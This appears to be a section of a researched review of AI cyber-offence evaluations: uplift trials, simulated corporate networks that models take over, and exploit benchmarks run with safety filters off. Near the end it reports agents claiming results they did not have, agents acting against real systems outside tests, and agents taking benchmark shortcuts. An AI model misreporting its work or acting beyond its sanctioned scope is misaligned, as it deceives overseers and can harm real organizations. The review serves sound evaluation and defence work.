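Much larger datasets exist, but they come from contests in which teams choose whether to use AI. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) covers one such contest, with 958 human-only teams and 120 teams whose AI agents ran tools under human oversight. About 73 percent of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46 percent of the human-only teams. The organizer, Hack The Box, later cautioned that its data "do not establish that AI caused teams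 to perform better," according to ITPro's *Top security teams use AI agents, says Hack The Box* (2026). Strong teams may be more likely to set up an agent.

### A trial in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much longer trial in another field. Over eight weeks, 153 novices worked in a laboratory on tasks that model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use language models. The trial raises the same question of how much written advice helps someone who has to act on it, though it provides no direct evidence about computers.

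Of the 77 people with models, 4 (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 people with only the internet (6.6 percent). Two more successes would have put the model group ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 40 percent with models and 19 percent without. With so few successes, the trial could not rule out that models doubled the success rate.

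The group with models was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In that group, 68.8 percent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of those without models, a difference just short of statistical significance. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that models raise success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. As in the RAND trial, the models seem to have helped people start and make progress more than they helped them finish.

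One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and can't easily put into words. Consistent with this, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Working at a terminal requires less of it, since typing a command takes no manual skill. Text could therefore be more useful for computer work, and probably is, than it was in the biology trial.

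### Copying a model's mistakes

Tacit knowledge was not the only obstacle. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for a task in which participants had to choose DNA fragments and a method of joining them before doing anything by hand. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly. But many had requested several fragments, only some of which were right, and the notebooks showed which ones they used.

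| Participants with models | Number |
|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right fragments in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 |

By the original count, 12 of the 56 people who made the right choice succeeded (21 percent). By the new count, it was 12 of 29 (41 percent). Many participants had therefore made a mistake before their manual skill mattered, and the transcripts show that the models often gave them incorrect advice. The new count doesn't prove that better advice would have led to success, because the people who chose wrongly might also have failed at the bench.

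An expert might have caught the errors, but a novice often can't, so the novice's judgment adds little protection. In a separate laboratory study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), models gave volunteers false details about the equipment, which badly confused them. Someone working on an office server could have the same trouble if a model described a menu that their version of the database program doesn't have.

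A model can sound confident when it is wrong, which can make its errors harder to catch. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 58 people identified phishing messages or network intrusions with a model's help. With this help, they raised fewer false alarms about phishing and missed fewer intrusions. But how definite the model sounded also influenced whether people trusted it and changed their decisions.

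Criminals seem to have the same problem. *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports the view of Selena Larson, a researcher at the security company Proofpoint, that attackers who rely on AI make many mistakes and show little sign of greater sophistication. Clumsy attackers are easier to detect, though, so the attackers a security company sees may not be typical.

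### The control group and the calendar

Measured uplift also depends on what the control group can use. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such studies, warns that search engines increasingly include AI-written answers and that participants can use a chatbot at home. If a model adds 20 points to the success rate and a quarter of the control group secretly gets the same benefit from a chatbot, the trial will measure an uplift of only 15 points.

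Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the network, including the summaries in search results, and only 4 of the 76 control participants reported using any. They also blocked email and messaging and banned participants from posting questions on forums. These rules made it easier to isolate the model's effect, but they also left the control group more isolated than most people are. An employee with a broken database can call a colleague, so a model may add less in an office than in a trial like this one.

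Time limits affect the result too. Meta's volunteers had an hour with the model, and RAND's participants had eight hours for the harder challenges. Someone with a real reason to get into a system or repair one may keep trying for weeks. But in the biology trial, which offered 156 hours of laboratory time, people who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

Models also improve faster than researchers can publish trials. When RAND published its results in May 2026, the newest model named in its summary was already nine months old. Four weeks later, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, had solved all the same challenges, each in under an hour. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person intervened only when a process hung.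 Solving all the challenges cost less than $20 in total.

The agent used a newer model and also ran the commands itself, so the improvement could have come from either change or both. Giving the 2026 models to new participants as chatbots would show how much came from the models, and giving the 2025 models a terminal would show how much came from removing the person. Either way, the small effects in the original trial no longer show what a novice can achieve with AI.

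### Whether people learn from the help

A person can complete a task with a model and be no better at it afterwards. The novices in Meta's trial felt they learned faster with the model, but the trial couldn't test this because they worked the hour without it first. If half of the volunteers had used the model first, their second, unaided hour would have shown whether they had learned anything they could use without it.

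*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) tested learning more directly, though in web programming. Its 54 computer science students built a website with either an AI agent that edited their code or an AI chatbot. The chatbot's users had to write the code themselves or adapt general examples, which is closer to carrying out a model's advice by hand. The agent's users had better code at first but understood it less.

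When the students later had to extend their websites without the agent, its former users did no worse overall, but they did do worse after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first version. That adjustment is hard to interpret because the tool affected the first version. A chatbot user whose code was as good as the agent's was probably already a strong programmer, and so likely to do well at extending it. The lower comprehension is better evidence that the agent's users learned less. Both groups had help from AI, so the study doesn't show whether the chatbot's users learned more or less than they would have on their own.

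## Simulated networks and events on real systems

A person carrying out a model's advice can catch a bad suggestion or give up after an hour. On a cyber range, the agent has to work for hours without anyone intervening. Capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks mostly test single skills, while an attack on a company network, like a repair involving several servers, takes many steps that depend on what earlier ones revealed.

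### The Last Ones

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines in four subnetworks. An agent starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from surveying it to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* from April 2026. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The three complete attempts account for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 total steps, so its other seven attempts averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average.

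In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. The newer version of Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial control equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had failed on that range, but it got stuck among the ordinary computers before reaching the industrial equipment.

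Published scores for "Mythos Preview" can differ because they refer to different versions. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes the early version as very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, which fits their equal scores on The Last Ones.

Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Three successes are consistent with a true rate from about 7 to 65 percent, and six with one from about 26 to 88 percent. The scores on The Last Ones alone don't establish that the newer version was better, although the Cooling Tower results also favor it.

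A small change in skill can also produce a large change in the completion rate. If all 32 steps were equally hard and one failed step ended the attempt, a model that got each step right 96.3 percent of the time would finish 30 percent of its attempts. Raising its success rate on each step to 98.4 percent would raise its completion rate to 60 percent.

It is hard to tell why an agent stops partway through a range. The downloadable model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks. On the range The Last Ones, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that this result doesn't show whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or couldn't sustain a long plan. The model's good results on short tasks make the second explanation more plausible, but AISI considers the range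 comparison weaker evidence because it has so few ranges.

### Tokens and tools

AISI allowed each attempt on The Last Ones up to 100 million tokens, which cost about $85 with Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit, so a higher one would probably have raised its score.

The limit for short tasks is much lower, at 2.5 million tokens. AISI estimates that six of those tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt within the limit, and the sixth on every attempt when AISI removed the limit. Failure under a low token limit is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the necessary knowledge.

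The agents in these tests usually work from a machine running Kali Linux, the system whose commands models had to write from memory in KaliBench. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), the attacking agent has full control of a Kali machine and knows the address of the entry point. It gets no map of the network or passwords for it, so it has to discover the local state by running commands.

### A harder network

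The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive software, and it doesn't penalize agents for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks that it already had access to.

AISI then built harder ranges, and in December it reported results for the hardest in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive research. It has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately include a way in. The agent's goal was to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows machines.

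In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem cut its twelfth run short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

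Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence about this network, since that result would be very unlikely if the true success rate were below about 70 percent. They are much weaker evidence about other networks, because all the runs used the same one.

The agents had no internet access, so their general knowledge of Windows networks had to come from training or from documentation on their own machine. They had to learn everything about this particular network by testing it. Help Net Security quotes AISI's technical report, which describes agents that formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools. Learning from text alone may not explain this behavior, because the training of such products almost certainly included practice with tools.

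Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. A setup error gave the agents more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they still had no login details. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' protective features. The range ran automated protection software, but no security team watched for intruders or responded to them. The range was also small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organizations rely on.

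Peter Haigh, a deputy technology chief at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, cautioned that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization or evade a capable security team. But he also said that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The test's limitations are therefore little reassurance for a company with old, unpatched machines.

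The lack of human defenders is harder to dismiss. An agent that works for 15 hours and tests many hypotheses produces a lot of unusual activity, and a security team that noticed it after two hours could disconnect the machine. Sperisen and colleagues also argue that future tests need active defenders.

### From a known flaw to a working attack

Cyber ranges test many skills at once, so they can't show which one a model lacks. Other benchmarks test a single stage, in which an agent already knows about a flaw in a program and has to exploit it.

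*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues) collects 898 such tasks from real software. The agent receives the program's source code, a description of the flaw, and an input that triggers it. To succeed, it has to run code it has no permission to run and retrieve a flag as proof. CyberGym, by comparison, counts a crash as success.

Each agent had one two-hour attempt per task. In the main experiment, the researchers switched off the providers' safety filters and the standard defenses that make such flaws harder to exploit. Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks (17 percent), GPT-5.5 solved 120 (13 percent), and GPT-5.4 solved 54. No other model solved more than 15. The researchers then switched the defenses back on and reran each model on the tasks it had solved.

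| | Tasks | Mythos Preview, defenses off | Mythos Preview, defenses on | GPT-5.5, defenses off | GPT-5.5, defenses on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 520 | 107 | 25 | 71 | 10 |
| V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome | 185 | 38 | 17 | 27 | 3 |
| Linux kernel | 193 | 12 | 3 | 22 | 8 |
| Total | 898 | 157 | 45 | 120 | 21 |

The defenses stopped most attacks, but Mythos Preview still succeeded on 45 tasks. Nobody knows the highest possible score, because some flaws may be impossible to exploit in this way. All the models together solved 239 tasks, including some in longer runs.

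The size of Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 depends on a scoring rule. An attack counted only if AI agents judged from the records that it used the flaw named in the task. Claude Code judged both models' attacks, and a second agent, running on GPT-5.5, judged only GPT-5.5's. Without the rule, Mythos Preview would have had 226 successes and GPT-5.5 210. Agents often found a different, easier flaw, which is a useful skill for an attacker but not the one the benchmark measures. The check is worthwhile because unintended shortcuts are common in agent tests. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, audited 2,385 records from 15 benchmarks and found cases in which a shortcut accounted for most or all of the score.

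More time helped Mythos Preview far more than Claude Opus 4.6. When the time per task was extended to six hours, Mythos Preview went from 127 successes at the two-hour mark to 204 at the end and was still finding new ones, while Claude Opus 4.6 went from 15 to 16. Mythos Preview's two-hour count was 157 in the main experiment, so a difference of 30 successes between two models might mean little.

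Some failures did not come from a lack of ability. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7 tasks, fewer than the older Opus 4.6, partly because it often labeled a flaw unusable early on and stopped. When the researchers restored OpenAI's normal safety filters, GPT-5.5 made no progress toward an attack on any task.

### Where progress stops

A pass-or-fail result doesn't distinguish an agent that never understood a flaw from one that nearly completed an attack. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides the process of exploiting a flaw into 16 graded achievements in five levels. Programs check each achievement without relying on a language model's judgment.

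The benchmark uses 41 known flaws in V8, with all the usual defenses on. Agents receive a description of the flaw and the code change that repaired it. Each model had three runs of up to 300 turns per flaw. The table shows the number of flaws on which each model reached each level in at least one run.

| | Reached the flawed code | Triggered the flaw | Gained limited control | Gained wider control | Ran its own code |
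|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent has limited control if it can read or change memory inside an area that V8 isolates from the rest of the program, and wider control if it can get outside that area.

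Every model could find the flawed code, but this mostly requires reading the repair, which identifies the faulty lines. The weaker models often couldn't trigger the flaw, and when they did, they rarely gained any control. GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained limited control on about a dozen flaws but then almost always failed to get past the wall. Mythos Preview finished on 18 of the 21 flaws where it got past the wall.

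Lee and Brumley doubt that the other models ran out of turns, because their runs stalled with very different amounts of the budget left. The type of flaw mattered more. For one type, the route from the flaw to limited control is short and documented, and several of the weaker models followed it that far. None of them gained any control through flaws in V8's compiler, where an exploit requires reasoning about several stages of processing and their timing. This is consistent with written knowledge taking a model part of the way and leaving it to work out the rest, but the compiler flaws may also just be harder.

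The scaffold made a smaller difference than the model. When GPT-5.5 ran in OpenAI's own coding agent, it completed an attack on one flaw instead of none. With reminders during the run, it gained limited control on 22 flaws instead of 13. With the same reminders, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained limited control on 8 flaws instead of 16, partly because more of its runs ended in connection errors.

The two benchmarks give very different success rates for the same model on the same program. With V8's defenses on, Mythos Preview succeeded on 17 of 185 tasks in ExploitGym (9 percent) and 18 of 41 in ExploitBench (44 percent). ExploitBench supplied the repair and allowed three runs, while ExploitGym normally withheld the repair and allowed one two-hour attempt. The benchmarks also used different flaws, so neither percentage is a general estimate of how often the model can attack V8.

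Both papers date from May 2026, so neither includes the models that later solved Zero Energy.

### Ordinary terminal work

*TerminalWorld* tested whether scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of difficult terminal tasks written by experts, predict performance on the kind of work people actually do. It turned public recordings of terminal sessions into 1,530 tasks, checked 200 of them by hand, and ran eight models on those 200.

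GPT-5.5 scored about 83 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0 but solved only 53.5 percent of the TerminalWorld tasks. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, solved 62.5 percent. Across the eight models, scores on the two benchmarks were weakly correlated (r = 0.20).

That correlation of 0.20 comes from only eight models, so its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, and the true relationship could be strong. The models' TerminalWorld scores are also close together, from 49.0 to 62.5 percent. With 200 tasks, a score near 55 percent is uncertain by about 7 points in either direction, so chance could easily change the order of several models.

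Comparing only strong models also lowers the correlation. Height is a poor predictor of success among professional basketball players, who are nearly all tall, but it would be a much better predictor in the general population. The eight models scored between 57 and 83 percent on Terminal-Bench. If adding much weaker models had tripled the spread of scores, the correlation would be about 0.52, assuming that the underlying relationship is linear and stays the same, and that individual models deviate from it as much as before.

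The 30-point drop for GPT-5.5 doesn't depend on the other models, but it could be because the TerminalWorld tasks are harder. The researchers prioritized long tasks that need specialized programs when they chose the 200, so the set is probably harder than a typical day's work. The Terminal-Bench scores were also the official published ones, which may come from other scaffolds. But a different scaffold isn't an obvious explanation for the drop, because GPT-5.5 did slightly worse on TerminalWorld with OpenAI's own coding agent, at 48.5 percent.

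The results by type of work are more useful to the administrator. On average, the models solved 87.5 percent of the tasks that involved setting up an environment, but only 39.3 percent of those that involved debugging and testing. Repairing the office's database is closer to debugging. The gap fits the distinction between general knowledge and local state, because installation steps are usually written down somewhere, while debugging requires finding out what is wrong with one particular system. Differences in the length and difficulty of the tasks could also contribute to the gap.

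In 55.3 percent of the failed attempts, the agent never ran a specialized program that the original solution had used. One agent had to produce a file in DjVu, a format for scanned documents. It spent 56 rounds building the file's contents by hand, although the machine already had two programs for the job. But skipping a program that a person used is not necessarily a mistake, because even in successful attempts, the median overlap between the agent's commands and the person's was only 21.4 percent.

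A model that gives up early on a difficult security flaw may still be good at ordinary work such as configuring a server. Opus 4.7 was the best of the eight models on TerminalWorld, which tests ordinary work, but it solved only 7 tasks in ExploitGym, an attack test where GPT-5.5 solved 120.

### Events on real systems

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers had used its Claude models in an espionage campaign against real organizations. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, describes it as the first large-scale campaign of its kind carried out almost entirely by AI. Anthropic said that Claude did most of the technical work through tools, while people chose the targets and made the important decisions. It also said that Claude sometimes claimed results it didn't have, such as working login details.

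False claims of this kind matter more in a real operation than in a test. A benchmark can check a flag automatically, but an attacker who receives a list of passwords has to try them, and an administrator who reads that a backup succeeded has to open the backup. Because people still have to do this checking, the share of the work that the AI carried out overstates how much they could safely leave to it.

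AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that during tests in 2026, agents at several organizations took actions their operators had not intended, and that AISI's own agents acted against real systems outside the test.

One well-documented case of an agent breaking into a real company's network is enough to show that agents can succeed outside simulations. The case also involves things that a cyber range leaves out, such as real users, old equipment and perhaps a security team.

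Known intrusions by agents don't establish how often agents succeed. Suppose investigators know of five successful intrusions. The success rate is 10 percent if agents made 50 attempts, but 0.01 percent if they made 50,000. The number of successes is also uncertain, because investigators hear only about intrusions that somebody detected and disclosed. A company that provides a model can see how customers use the model on the company's servers, but not what people do with a downloaded copy on their own machines.

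A case report also seldom shows how much the model contributed. The attackers in the espionage campaign chose their targets and supplied the tools, and they might have broken into some of the same organizations without AI. Measuring the model's contribution would require a control group of attackers working without it, which researchers can arrange on a cyber range but not against real companies.
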